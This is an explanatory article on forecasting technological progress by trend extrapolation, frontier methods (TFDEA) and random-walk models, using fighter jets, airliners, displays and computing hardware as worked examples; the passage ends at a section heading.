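# Forecasting AI and computing progress from the technological frontier, from rates of change and from trend lines

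## Background: three ways to forecast how fast a technology improves

Technology forecasting means estimating how well a technology will perform at a future date, or when it will reach some level of performance. Governments and firms use it to decide what to build, what to buy and when to wait. Some methods collect expert judgement. Others use records of past performance, and three of these apply to computing hardware and artificial intelligence: trend extrapolation, frontier methods and scaling laws.

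A planner designing a data centre might need a processor twice as fast as the best one on sale today, at the same power draw and price. No such chip exists, and the planner wants to know when one will. Someone waiting for an AI model with a given test score at a given price per query has the same problem.

Trend extrapolation is the simplest approach. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) describe it as fitting the line or curve that best matches the historical data, then continuing it into the future. The planner would plot the speed of past processors against their release dates and read off the year in which the line reaches the desired speed. The forecast leaves out power and price unless the planner includes them in the measure, for instance by plotting speed per watt.

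A frontier method uses all the attributes at once. The planner lists the processors on sale with their speed, power draw and price, and keeps those that no other product, or mixture of products, beats. These make up the frontier, or state of the art, which is the best performances, or best combinations of performance and cost, available at a given date. New products push the frontier outward. Its rate of change is the factor by which it improves in a year, so 1.15 means 15% a year. At that rate, a chip twice as good as today's frontier is about five years away, since 1.15 to the fifth power is 2.01.

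A scaling law is a formula, fitted to data, that predicts an AI model's test score or its loss (a measure of how badly it predicts data) from inputs such as training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. Because the formula does not include time, predicting when a model will reach a given score also requires forecasting when a developer will pay for the necessary compute. Any error in that forecast shifts the predicted date by the same amount.

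### Levels and dates

A forecast can estimate either the level a technology will reach by a given date or the date when it will reach a given level. For example, Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, expected the most economical circuit of 1975 to hold 65,000 components. Nelson and Timson (1974), in *Relating Technology to Acquisition Costs*, used the predicted "time of arrival" of a jet engine with specified technical characteristics to improve estimates of its cost.

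A steady trend can be used to forecast either the level a technology will reach by a given date or the date it will reach a given level, but the errors are measured differently. Suppose the forecast level is 10% too high. If the technology doubles every year, the corresponding date is wrong by about seven weeks. If it improves 15% a year, the date is wrong by about eight months, and at 2% a year, by almost five years. A date forecast for a slowly improving technology can therefore be years off even when the matching level forecast is close, and it is hard to compare a method whose errors are in years with one whose errors are in percent.

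### Why several attributes give no single trend line

Suppose one chip on the market is very fast but runs hot, while another is half as fast and draws a quarter of the power. The first is the state of the art on a chart of speed, and the second on a chart of speed per watt. If the two types improve at different rates, the charts will also lead to different forecast dates for the planner's chip, which has to meet all three requirements. For example, in *Technological Forecasting Based on Segmented Rate of Change*, Lim (2015) estimated that the need for better power efficiency could delay an exascale supercomputer, which does a billion billion operations a second, by up to four years compared with a forecast from the performance curve alone.

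One solution is to combine the attributes into an index, but then somebody has to choose the weights. *A Method for Estimating and Controlling the Cost of Extending Technology* (Greer, 1988) describes how Gordon and Munson tried this in 1981 on computers introduced between 1951 and 1980. Their index combined speed, operations per dollar and maximum memory, which they weighted by judgement at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. When they fitted the weights statistically instead, they got 0.14, 0.38 and 0.49, so speed went from the highest weight to the lowest for the same computers.

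A frontier can advance at different rates in different product niches, as Lim and Anderson (2014) found in *Improving Forecast Accuracy by a Segmented Rate of Change in Technology Forecasting*. A single rate for the whole market would be too fast for some niches and too slow for others.

### The average product and the best product

An ordinary fitted line tracks the average product, while the frontier depends only on the best ones, so the two can move at different rates. If one or two firms pull ahead while the rest stand still, the frontier advances a long way but the average barely changes. The average can also rise when the frontier does not move, as when weaker firms catch up with last year's leaders.

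The planner needs one chip from one supplier, so the best product is usually the relevant one. But the frontier is more sensitive to errors than an average is, since a single misreported specification can shift it.

Trend extrapolation can also follow the best performers instead of the average. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from chess. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Their trend line ran through record performances, so it was in effect a frontier with one attribute. A frontier method adds a way to handle several attributes together.

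### From Moore's line to frontier forecasting

Gordon Moore was director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he wrote the 1965 article. He observed that, at any given time, a certain number of components per integrated circuit minimizes the cost of each component. Adding components lowers the cost of each until so many circuits come out faulty that the cost rises again. In 1965 the lowest-cost number was about 50, and it had been doubling roughly every year. According to the Computer History Museum's history page *1965*, Moore drew the line through five points, from 1959 to 1964. It is a single trend line, although the count it tracks already reflects a trade-off between the number of components and the cost of each.

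American military planners wanted something similar for engines and missiles, whose performance couldn't be adequately described by a single number. Greer traces an important step to Dodson and Graver, who in 1969 represented the state of the art as a curved surface in a space with one axis per attribute. Moving along the surface trades some of one attribute for more of another, and only moving outward counts as progress. In 1970 Dodson used four attributes to fit a flat version, a hyperplane, to seven missile propulsion systems completed between 1951 and 1955. Rocket motors from 1957 to 1961 lay increasingly far above it.

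Alexander and Nelson (1972), in *Measuring Technological Change*, turned this kind of surface into an equation for dates. Working at the RAND Corporation, they collected 47 American aircraft turbine engines from the early 1940s to the late 1960s. For each they recorded when it passed its Model Qualification Test, normally a 150-hour endurance run that came before installation in production aircraft. They then used regression, which finds the best-fitting equation, to predict the date from the engine's characteristics:

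date = −1187.5 + 156 ln(turbine inlet temperature) + 18.8 ln(thrust) − 26.5 ln(weight) − 20.6 ln(fuel consumption) + 11.7 ln(maximum dynamic pressure) + 13.0 (for turboprops and turboshafts only)

The date is in quarters of a year, counted from the end of 1942. Fuel consumption is per pound of thrust, and ln is the natural logarithm. The coefficients convert changes in performance into time. Doubling the thrust with everything else unchanged moves the calculated date 13 quarters later, a little over three years, and making the engine 10% lighter moves it about eight months later. An engine that passes its test before the calculated date is ahead of the trend.

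The equation accounted for 90% of the variation in dates, but its standard error, a measure of the typical miss, was 9.6 quarters by Greer's account, or nearly two and a half years. That is precise enough to tell one decade's engines from another's, though not to separate two rival designs. The equation also averages across manufacturers. When Alexander and Nelson fitted the two major ones, General Electric and Pratt & Whitney, separately, they found that these firms could supply a comparable engine about two years before the rest.

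The approach requires continuity, meaning that the same attributes must describe old and new products and each development must be able to start where the last one ended. Alexander and Nelson excluded basic research and invention for this reason. The assumption held up fairly well in their sample, where equations for the earlier and later halves of the data were statistically indistinguishable. Choosing the attributes was harder. An equation with only performance attributes fitted worse than one that included turbine inlet temperature, which engine users do not care about directly, and they suspected that temperature was a proxy for characteristics they had left out. Twelve years later, *Measuring Technological Change of Heterogeneous Products* (Alexander and Mitchell, 1984) estimated such equations for milling machines, airliners and turbine engines. It concluded that, because of omitted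 variables, product characteristics could not be relied on to measure technological change adequately.

Gordon and Munson fitted an S-shaped growth curve to their index and obtained a ceiling for computing about 25% above the IBM 3033, a mainframe of the time. Greer calculated in 1988 that the leading computers had already beaten the 3033 by between 4,340% and 6,200%, depending on the set of weights used. The ceiling was far too low under both sets, so the error came from inferring a limit from data that didn't show one, rather than from the choice of weights.

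Joseph Martino extended Dodson's surfaces in 1985 and applied them to clipper ships, jet engines, propeller aircraft and power transistors. In most cases the newer generation's surface lay outside the older one, as expected. For power transistors the two surfaces crossed, so the old technology was still better for some combinations of power, speed and voltage, which no single index could have shown.

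Later frontier forecasters adopted a tool from outside engineering. Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes (1978), in *Measuring the efficiency of decision making units*, wanted to compare public bodies such as schools, whose results have no market price. Their method, data envelopment analysis (DEA), scores each school by the ratio of its weighted outputs to its weighted inputs. Each school gets the weights that maximize its score, provided that no school in the comparison would score above 1 with those weights. A school that still scores below 1 is inefficient, because under any weighting some other school does better. The best performers form the frontier. The analyst doesn't have to decide in advance whether arithmetic counts for more than attitude, or speed for more than memory, a decision that had caused problems for the computer index. Charnes and colleagues also noted that one could detect technological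 change by entering the same unit as a separate case in each period.

Researchers began using DEA to forecast technology in 2001. In *Further Examination of Moore's Law with Data Envelopment Analysis* (2002), Anderson, Färe and colleagues argued that transistor count gives a limited view of a microprocessor, and used DEA to measure progress on a broader set of attributes. They also dropped the assumption that every product is state of the art when it is released, which matters in any market with budget models. The resulting method, technology forecasting using data envelopment analysis (TFDEA), measures "the rate of frontier shift" (*Technology Forecasting Using DEA in the Presence of Infeasibility*, 2018), from which the forecaster estimates when future technologies will arrive. Like Alexander and Nelson's equation, TFDEA produces dates, but it bases them on the best products instead of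 the average ones.

### How AI forecasters ranked the methods in 2020

AI forecasting developed largely separately from this work. In 2020 Gruetzemacher and colleagues published a Delphi study, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. The team invited 32 experts in economics, technology forecasting and AI forecasting, and 15 took part. The first round produced a list of questions and 29 methods. In the second, 12 of the 15 scored the items from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility, and they could skip any item.

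| Method | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of statistics and judgement | 4.52 | 3.78 |
| Extrapolation | 4.07 | 4.40 |
| Delphi | 3.69 | 4.29 |
| Prediction markets | 3.18 | 3.71 |
| Average of all 29 methods | 3.64 | 3.88 |

Extrapolation ranked fifth for importance and near the top for feasibility, but only six people scored it, so a difference of a few tenths between two methods means little. The scores also reflect what experts believed before there was much of a track record to judge by. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cited earlier evidence that extrapolation worked for technology in general, but added that there was none yet for AI. The panel seems to have recognized this lack of evidence, because it rated how best to validate forecasts of AI progress as the most important research question, with a score of 4.62.

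Scaling laws were new in 2020, and the study mentioned them only in its commentary. It noted that loss may fall smoothly as compute grows, but that progress on actual tasks was often much less smooth, and that nobody understood well what a given loss implied for performance on those tasks.

The list of 29 methods does not include frontier analysis, which was first used on microprocessors nearly two decades earlier. The list came from suggestions the fifteen experts made in the first round, so the panel did not vote the method down; most likely, none of them had suggested it.

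## How frontier forecasting works, step by step

TFDEA starts with a list of products, their specifications and their release dates. The forecaster picks a cut-off date and works out how fast the frontier was advancing before it. The forecaster then measures how far a planned product lies beyond the frontier and converts that distance into years.

Analysts usually apply DEA to units such as schools, which they can measure every year. The Malmquist index, a common measure of productivity change, compares the same units at two dates. Products don't fit this pattern, because a manufacturer releases a processor once, with fixed specifications, and its successor may follow three months or three years later. Inman and Anderson (2004) designed the method for such data and described it in a presentation called *TFDEA*. They compare a product's specifications with the frontier at different dates,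 and the change in the product's score shows how far the frontier moved between those dates.

### Choosing the attributes

The forecaster sorts the attributes into inputs, where less is better, and outputs, where more is better. For database systems, Inman and Anderson used total cost as the input and transactions per minute as the output. In *Applying Technology Forecasting to New Product Development Target Setting of LCD Panels*, Lim, Runde and Anderson (2013) used weight and the width of the bezel (the frame around the picture), both per inch of screen, as the inputs for liquid crystal displays. Their outputs were screen size, number of pixels and contrast ratio. They also wanted to include manufacturing cost, but companies calculate it in different ways and keep it confidential.

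Some products have no obvious input. Inman, Anderson and Harmon (2006), in *Predicting U.S. Jet Fighter Aircraft Introductions from 1944 to 1982*, gave every jet an input of 1 and compared the jets on four outputs: top speed, average flying time between failures, payload, and the range of their beyond-visual-range missiles.

The forecaster also has to choose between an output-oriented model, which measures how much more output the frontier offers for the same inputs, and an input-oriented model, which measures how much less input the frontier needs for the same outputs. In the display study, Lim and colleagues chose output orientation because manufacturers at the time cared more about screen performance than about making panels lighter.

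The forecaster also chooses how to treat products of different sizes. Under constant returns to scale, DEA assumes that doubling every input of a real product gives a feasible product with double the outputs. That isn't realistic for a display, so the study used variable returns to scale, which allow averages of existing products but no scaling up or down.

Different choices lead to different forecasts, and it is often unclear in advance which to use. Lim and colleagues tried a range of settings and chose partly by how accurately each one forecast panels released after the cut-off, so their reported error is probably lower than their error on new products would be.

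### Scoring a product against the frontier

Suppose three chips have the same price. Chip A has a speed of 100 and a memory of 10, chip B has a speed of 10 and a memory of 100, and chip K has 50 of each. Neither A nor B beats K on both attributes, but the average of A and B has 55 of each. DEA counts this average as part of the frontier, so K scores 1.1, meaning its speed and memory would both have to rise by 10% to reach the frontier.

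With more products and attributes, a linear program finds the best mix. This is a type of optimization problem in which the quantity to maximize and all the constraints are simple weighted sums. Let xᵢⱼ be the amount of input i in product j, and yᵣⱼ the amount of output r. The share of product j in the mix is λⱼ, and the score is φ. To score product k, Lim, Anderson and Inman (2014), in *Choosing Effective Dates From Multiple Optima in Technology Forecasting*, maximize φ subject to these constraints:

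| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Σⱼ λⱼxᵢⱼ ≤ xᵢₖ for every input i | The mix uses no more of any input than product k does. |
| Σⱼ λⱼyᵣⱼ ≥ φyᵣₖ for every output r | The mix provides at least φ times as much of every output as product k. |
| Σⱼ λⱼ = 1 | The shares add up to 1, so the mix is an average of products and not a scaled-up or scaled-down one. This is the variable-returns condition. |
| λⱼ = 0 if product j came out after the comparison date | The mix contains only products that existed at that date. |
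| λⱼ ≥ 0 | No product has a negative share. |

Maximizing the sum of the scores solves the programs for all products at once and gives the same answers as solving them one by one. When every product has an input of 1, as the jets do, the input constraint always holds because the shares add up to 1. The scores then depend only on the outputs.

A product on the frontier scores 1. A score of 1.5 means that the frontier offers 50% more of every output. A planned product can score below 1, which DEA researchers call super-efficiency, because the mix contains only existing products. At a score of 0.8, the best available mix reaches only 80% of the planned outputs, so the plan's outputs are 1.25 times the frontier's.

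The mix has to match φ times *every* output, so a big lead in one attribute is enough for a very low score. A jet with five times the missile range of any predecessor and ordinary figures otherwise scores 0.2. A jet five times better than the frontier in every attribute also scores 0.2, so TFDEA puts both equally far ahead, although the second would surely be much harder to build.

### From scores to a rate of change

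The forecaster scores each past product twice, first as of its release date and then as of the cut-off date, which gives its current score. A release score of 1 means the product was state of the art when it came out. A current score above 1 means later products have surpassed it. The forecaster calculates rates of change only from products that meet both conditions.

The current score shows how far the frontier has moved past a product, but not how long that took. The products in the mix may come from several different years, so TFDEA uses their average release date, weighted by their shares. This is the effective date:

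effective date = Σⱼ λⱼtⱼ

where tⱼ is the release date of product j. If chip A came out in 2020 and chip B in 2024, the half-and-half mix that beats chip K has an effective date of 2022. The rate of change is then

rate of change = (current score)^(1 / (effective date − release date))

The exponent converts the total improvement into a yearly factor. If the frontier moved 21% past a product in two years, the rate is the square root of 1.21, or 1.10.

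Lim and colleagues applied this to the fighter jets with a cut-off of 1960. The F100 first flew in 1953 and was state of the art at the time. By 1960 a mix of jets with an effective date of 1956.162 was 1.405405 times as good. The gap is 3.162 years, and 1.405405 to the power 1/3.162 is 1.1136, or 11.4% a year. Five other jets also qualified:

| Jet | First flight | Current score | Effective date | Rate of change |
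|---|---|---|---|---|
| F80 | 1944 | 1.680 | 1957.178 | 1.040 |
| F84 | 1946 | 1.962 | 1958.151 | 1.057 |
| F86 | 1947 | 1.732 | 1957.294 | 1.055 |
| F89 | 1949 | 1.200 | 1956.000 | 1.026 |
| F94 | 1950 | 1.916 | 1955.573 | 1.124 |
| F100 | 1953 | 1.405 | 1956.162 | 1.114 |

The six rates average 1.069, so the frontier moved by about 6.9% a year. The other six jets in the data up to 1960 were still on the frontier, so they contributed no rates to the average. In the display study, 88 of the 389 panels were state of the art at release, and only 30 of those determined the average rate of 1.17.

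Leaving out products that are still on the frontier can make progress look faster than it was. In the airliner data that Lim and colleagues analysed, the Boeing 747-400 entered service in 1989, and by 2007 nothing had surpassed its combination of attributes. Those 18 years are evidence of slow progress in that part of the market. But the 747-400 can't be included in the average rate of progress, which covers only the parts of the frontier that moved. Its effective date is its own release date, so calculating the exponent in the formula would mean dividing by zero.

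### Dating a planned product

The last step is to score the planned product against the frontier at the cut-off and calculate how long the frontier will take to reach it:

forecast date = effective date + ln(1/score) / ln(average rate of change)

Lim and colleagues illustrate this with three existing products, a, b and c, the newest from 2011, and a design d that its maker plans to release in 2013. For the same input, d has an output of 10, while the best mix of existing products has an output of 6. The score is 6/10, or 0.6, so d is 10/6, or 1.667, times better than its target on the frontier. If products improve by 15% a year, an improvement of that size takes n years, where 1.15ⁿ = 1.667, so n = ln(1.667)/ln(1.15) = 3.655.

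Counting from 2011, d should arrive in 2014.655, more than a year and a half after its planned release. Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that its specifications are ambitious. The product will probably beat its competitors if the maker meets the deadline, but there is a considerable risk that the maker will miss it.

The same formula gives a date for the F15. Its score against the 1960 frontier was 0.3, with an effective date of 1956, so it was 3.33 times better than the mix. At 6.9% a year, that improvement takes 17.97 years, which gives a predicted date of 1973.97. The F15 first flew in 1972.

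This date depends heavily on two old jets, the F94 and the F100, the fastest of the six. Without them, the average rate drops to 1.045 and the F15's date moves to late 1983. A forecaster in 1960 would have had no obvious reason to exclude them, but could not have known whether the next two decades would look more like those two jets or the other four.

The starting date matters even more. The original version of TFDEA used a static frontier date, counting all years to and from the cut-off. Inman later introduced the effective date, also called a dynamic frontier date. With a static date of 1960, the same jet scores give an average rate of only 1.043 and put the F15 in 1988. The jets it was compared with came from about 1956, but the static version treats them as if they were new in 1960. This makes past progress seem to have taken longer, which lowers the estimated rate, and it starts the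 forecast from a later year. Both effects delay the predicted date. The problem should be smaller in markets where new products reach the frontier every few months, and the display study used a static date.

Forecasters can also use the rate to predict specifications instead of dates. In the display study, the state of the art in 2012 was a 41-inch screen with 2.7 million pixels and a contrast ratio of 2,133. Multiplying all three by 1.17 every year for five years gives a 90-inch screen with 5.9 million pixels and a contrast ratio of 4,671 in 2017. Few buyers want every attribute to grow like this, so Lim and colleagues also calculated other combinations on the projected frontier. For instance, a 57-inch screen with 4.4 million pixels would need a contrast ratio of about 11,300 to be state of the art in 2017.

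A product far ahead of today's frontier may still be behind when it comes out. The F16 was about three times better than the 1960 frontier, and TFDEA dated it to 1971.8. It flew in 1974, and by then four newer jets had moved the frontier 7.5% past it.

### Several solutions with different dates

Sometimes several mixes give the same score but have different effective dates. In the four-product example, this happens because a, b and c lie on the same straight edge of the frontier. The target for d can be a mix of a and c, with an effective date of about 2010.4, or a mix of b and c, with an effective date of about 2008.5. Mixes of all three give every date in between. Adding 3.655 years to the first two dates gives forecasts of about 2014 and 2012, so the planned release in 2013 could be up to about a year earlier or later than forecast, depending on which mix the software finds.

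Inman and colleagues noticed this problem in 2006 and marked two of their seven jet forecasts as uncertain because of it. Lim and colleagues found that the F14 could have an effective date of 1953 or 1956, which moves its forecast first flight from 1977 to 1980. They also ran the same calculation in three software packages and got different results, so two researchers with identical data could publish different forecasts.

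With the airliners, the ambiguity affected the rate of change. The Boeing 787-9 was only 4.5% better than its target on the 2007 frontier, but airliners had been improving so slowly that this lead equalled two decades of progress. Choosing the latest possible effective dates gave an average rate of 0.20% a year and a forecast of 2024.3. Choosing the earliest gave 0.21% and a forecast of 2022.4. This small difference in the rate moved the forecast by almost two years.

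Their solution is to add a second goal to the linear program. The software first finds the best score for each product, then holds the scores fixed and looks for the mix with either the earliest or the latest effective date. Either rule makes the result reproducible if the researcher reports which one they used. Choosing the earliest dates gave more accurate forecasts for both jets and airliners, but Lim and colleagues did not think two cases were enough to recommend it in general. Running both rules takes little extra work and shows whether the ambiguity affects a forecast.

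Neither date rule is the default in the R package described in Lim (2023), *Distance Measure Based Judgment and Learning*. The default second goal is unrelated to dates, so users have to select a date rule themselves.

Effective dates can also go wrong by falling before the release of the product that was surpassed, which makes the elapsed time negative. The Boeing 777-200ER was state of the art when it entered service in 1997, and by 2007 a mix of other airliners was about 1% better. At least one of them must have been newer, but others were old enough to bring their average release date down to 1995.8. The formula therefore gave a rate of 0.992, as if the technology had got worse by 0.8% a year.

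An earlier study had included this figure in its average, but Lim and colleagues excluded it and left the underlying problem for later research. With the latest effective dates, putting the 777-200ER back in cuts the average rate to 0.11% a year and moves the forecast for the 787-9 from 2024 to 2044.

### Designs without a score

For some designs, the linear program has no solution. Suppose power draw is an input, every existing chip draws at least 100 watts, and the planned chip draws 80. The shares in the mix add up to 1, so every mix draws at least 100 watts and none satisfies the input constraint. The chip therefore has no score and no forecast date. This is a serious limitation, since forecasters might want to date just such a design, one that uses less of an input than any existing product.

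Iamratanakul, Anderson and Inman (2005) had already encountered this problem with projectors in *Measuring the Changing Capabilities of Computer Display Projectors Using TFDEA*. *Technology Forecasting Using DEA in the Presence of Infeasibility* addresses it with a modified program that gives the same scores as the original wherever the original has a solution. For display panels that previously had no score, the modified program produced a forecast that the paper calls reasonable.

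A simpler way around the problem is to have no real inputs. In *Technology Trajectory Mapping Using Data Envelopment Analysis* (2016), Lim and Anderson gave each display panel an input of 1 and used the reciprocals of weight, response time and energy consumption as outputs, so that a lighter panel has a higher value. An output-oriented program of this kind always has a solution, because a low enough φ satisfies every output constraint. But using reciprocals also changes the comparison, because the mix no longer has to match the planned chip's power draw, only to reach some fraction of its efficiency. The forecast date may therefore be different even for designs that had a score before.

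### Extreme weights

Choosing the most favourable weights for each product can give strange results. The jet with five times the missile range scores 0.2 because all the weight is on missile range and none is on speed, payload or reliability, although no air force would judge an aircraft by missile range alone.

Specialized products benefit most from this. In the 2016 display study, a Samsung panel from 2007 was 51% better than the frontier formed by the other panels up to 2012. It was a 57-inch screen for outdoor information displays, with high brightness and contrast. A company planning an ordinary television would learn little from how long other panels took to match that screen.

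*Incorporating Value Judgment in Technology Forecasting Using Data Envelopment Analysis* (Lim and Anderson, 2013) therefore added weight restrictions to TFDEA. One type, called an assurance region, limits the ratio between two weights. The forecaster might require, for example, that contrast count for between half and twice as much as resolution, once both are on a comparable scale. Products with one extreme attribute then score less well, and fewer products are state of the art.

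Someone has to choose the limits, and Inman and colleagues suggested starting from weights that Joseph Martino had used in an earlier scoring model for the same jets. Choosing limits brings back some of the judgement that DEA was supposed to remove, although a range is easier to defend than a single number. Hindsight is also hard to avoid when the forecaster tests the method on past data, because any expert asked today about the priorities of 1960 knows which aircraft came next.

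Restrictions can't correct for an attribute that is missing from the data. The F5E scored 0.2, the same as the F14, and flew earlier than TFDEA predicted. Inman and colleagues explain that its designers sacrificed flight range, which at 120 miles was the shortest in the study. Range was not one of the four outputs, so the F5E looked more advanced than it was.

### Replacing the single rate

Using one average rate implies that every part of the frontier moves at the same speed and will continue to do so. Durmuşoğlu and Dereli (2011), in *On the technology forecasting using data envelopment analysis (TFDEA)*, call the constant rate the method's "fundamental handicap". A constant rate doesn't match the progress of displays, which was fastest in 2001 and 2006 and slowed down afterwards. Iamratanakul and colleagues found that progress in projectors was accelerating.

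One fix is to use different rates for different parts of the frontier, as in Lim and Anderson's segmented method. The forecaster calculates a local rate for each product on the current frontier by averaging the rates of the older products it helped to surpass. Each older product's rate is weighted by the current product's share in the mix that surpassed that older product.

For example, suppose that the frontier consists of a fast chip P and a low-power chip Q, and that they have surpassed three older chips. One has a rate of 1.20 and its mix contains only P. The next has a rate of 1.16, and its mix is half P and half Q. The last has a rate of 1.05 and a mix of Q alone. The local rates are then

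P: (1 × 1.20 + 0.5 × 1.16) / 1.5 = 1.187

Q: (0.5 × 1.16 + 1 × 1.05) / 1.5 = 1.087

A planned product's individualized rate is the average of the local rates, weighted by the product's own mix. If its target is 80% P and 20% Q, its rate is 1.167, and a design twice as good as the target is 4.5 years away. A design twice as good as Q alone is 8.3 years away. The ordinary TFDEA average of 1.137 would give 5.4 years for both.

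Local rates depend on even fewer products than the overall average does. The six jet rates would have to cover the entire frontier, so some segments might have just one. A frontier product that has not helped to surpass another product has no local rate. Segmentation is therefore most useful with large datasets and clearly different product families. Lim and Anderson reported that it produced more accurate forecasts in tests on six earlier applications.

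The other fix is to let the rate change over time. Durmuşoğlu and Dereli fit a cubic curve to the past rates and use it in place of their average. The forecaster then multiplies the yearly factors together until they reach the required improvement, because dividing two logarithms works only for a constant rate. In the example with design d, suppose the rate starts at 1.15 and falls by 0.02 each year. The frontier then takes 4.9 years to improve by a factor of 1.667, compared with 3.7 years at a constant rate of 1.15.

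The curve needs a lot of data too. A cubic has four coefficients, so fitting one to the six jet rates would leave almost no data to test it against. Cubics tend to rise or fall steeply beyond the range of the data, and this risk is greatest in forecasts many years ahead, where a constant rate is also least plausible. *Computer assisted technology intelligence* (2018) describes software that offers other ways to estimate the changing rate, including regression, neural networks and system dynamics, which simulates feedback between causes. These methods can fit past changes more flexibly, but they still require an assumption about how the rate will change after the data end.

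### What the method assumes

TFDEA assumes that trade-offs are convex, which means that any average of existing products could also be made. This is often reasonable for attributes that engineers can adjust gradually, but less so for displays, because manufacturers cut panels from large sheets of glass and screen sizes go up in steps. In the earlier chip example, K lost its place on the frontier to an average of A and B that nobody sells and might be impossible to make.

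Forecasters can drop this assumption by comparing each product only with real products, one at a time. The resulting frontier is called a free disposal hull, and Lim's R package includes it as an option. K would then be state of the art, because no single chip beats it on both attributes. But more products stay on this frontier, so forecasters can calculate rates of change from fewer products.

The method also assumes the data has no errors, although products with overstated specifications are more likely to end up on the frontier. For the jets, a 10% error in a planned aircraft's score moves its date by about 1.4 years. For the airliners, which improved by only 0.2% a year, a 1% error moves it by five years. TFDEA gives a single date with no margin of error. In the first display study, Lim, Runde and Anderson checked unusual values against other sources and removed those they couldn't confirm.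 This is sensible, but a forecaster who does it too strictly could also remove a real breakthrough.

Finally, TFDEA assumes that all outputs improve by the same factor every year while the inputs stay the same. Segmented and time-varying rates relax parts of this assumption, but they still require the same attributes to remain relevant. Inman and Anderson found that their database forecasts were "still prone to disruptive technologies". Fighter jets changed in a similar way after 1982, when dogfighting became less important and designers began to care about stealth. Inman and colleagues noted that a forecast for those later aircraft would probably need a measure of radar visibility, and that secrecy could make the data hard to get.

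## How trend lines, patent-based rates and scaling laws work, and what each method assumes

TFDEA projects progress at a constant yearly rate, and so does the most common kind of trend line. The forecaster plots a measure such as speed or cost against time on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height. A technology that improves by the same percentage each year then follows a straight line. Log-linear regression finds the line

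ln y = a + b × year

that comes closest to the past values y, by minimizing the sum of the squared vertical gaps. The rate of change is e^b, so a slope of 0.14 means 1.15, or 15% a year.

Forecasters can also fit a growth curve instead of a straight line. Tsai and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of trend extrapolation and found that growth curves, which usually level off at a ceiling, were still popular. Early in a technology's life, an S-shaped curve looks almost the same as an exponential one, which is how Gordon and Munson came to put the limit of computing just above a 1970s mainframe. A log-linear line assumes instead that no limit will matter before the target date. That assumption can't hold for long on an AI test scored in percent, since no model can score above 100%.

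Regression also assumes that deviations from the line are temporary. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) fits a line to the cost of solar electricity from 1977 to 2009. Costs had risen in the last few years of that period because materials had become more expensive, so the line ended well below the latest figure, and the forecast for the next year was a sharp drop. That forecast is reasonable if the rise was temporary, as industry experts believed at the time, but a forecaster who expects the higher costs to last needs a different model.

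### The random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, start each forecast from the latest value instead of from the line. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes every year by a constant amount, the drift μ, plus a random shock n:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

This is a random walk with drift. A bad year raises the expected cost in every later year, and the cost has no tendency to return to the earlier trend line. If a chip is 20% better than the trend, we would expect later chips to lose that lead under regression but keep it under the random walk.

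The natural estimate of the drift is the average yearly change. When the forecaster adds up the changes, all the intermediate values cancel out, leaving

estimated μ = (last value − first value) / m

where the values are logarithms and m is the number of yearly changes. The estimated rate therefore depends only on the two end points, so an unusual first or last year can distort it. The values in between affect only the estimate of K, the standard deviation of the shocks, which measures how erratic progress is.

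For a forecast τ years ahead, the expected squared error, in logarithms, is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from new shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the true drift. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift, whose effect grows with every year of the forecast. With ten yearly changes, the bracket is 1.1 for a forecast one year ahead and 20 for ten years ahead, so the typical error grows about fourfold. Beyond ten years, uncertainty about the drift adds more to the error than new shocks do.

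The forecaster also has to estimate K, which multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of yearly changes. With 30 changes this adds about 7% to the squared error, but with five it doubles it. Because K is estimated, the errors follow Student's t-distribution, in which large misses are more common than in the normal distribution.

Putting Farmer and Lafond's estimates of drift and volatility into the basic formula gives these typical errors (one standard deviation) for a forecast five years ahead from ten yearly changes:

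| Technology | Rate of change in output per dollar | K | Cost wrong by a factor of | Date wrong by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 1.65 | 0.24 | 1.9 | 1.3 years |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 1.57 | 0.38 | 2.8 | 2.3 years |
| Hard disks | 1.79 | 0.32 | 2.4 | 1.5 years |
| Solar modules | 1.11 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 4.1 years |

Solar modules have the smallest error in cost and the largest in time, which is typical of technologies that improve more slowly. Farmer and Lafond found that volatility (K) increases with the rate of improvement, roughly as K = 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly fall in log cost. By that formula, forecast dates are about twice as uncertain for a technology improving at 2% a year as for one improving at 65%.

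To test the model, Farmer and Lafond took 53 technologies, from chemicals and household appliances to computer hardware, and made 6,391 forecasts of costs up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed the difference to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. A version of the model with an autocorrelation parameter of 0.63 matched the errors at almost every horizon.

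The parameter value of 0.63 may be compensating for other faults in the model. When they estimated the parameter from the individual cost histories, the average was only about 0.25, and a model with that value didn't fit the distribution of errors. They acknowledge that most of the histories are too short to show whether the model is correctly specified. This may not matter much to someone who only wants realistic error bars, since 0.63 gives about the right width.

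The tests also suggest that using older data improves forecasts. Errors fell as the number of yearly changes used rose from 4 to 16, by about as much as expected if the underlying rates were stable. If large structural breaks had been common, the older data would have helped less. More than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few of the histories were long enough to check this.

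The choice of technologies probably makes these results look better than a forecaster could have expected. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that had not improved significantly over their full history. One was nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster partway through that history couldn't have known which to leave out. The error bars therefore apply to technologies that go on improving, and don't include the risk that one stops improving altogether.

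With error bars, a forecaster can also estimate how likely an outcome is, which a single trend line doesn't show. Using 33 yearly changes and the larger autocorrelation, Farmer and Lafond expected solar modules to keep getting about 10% cheaper each year, with a 5% chance that they would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

### Does time or production drive the trend?
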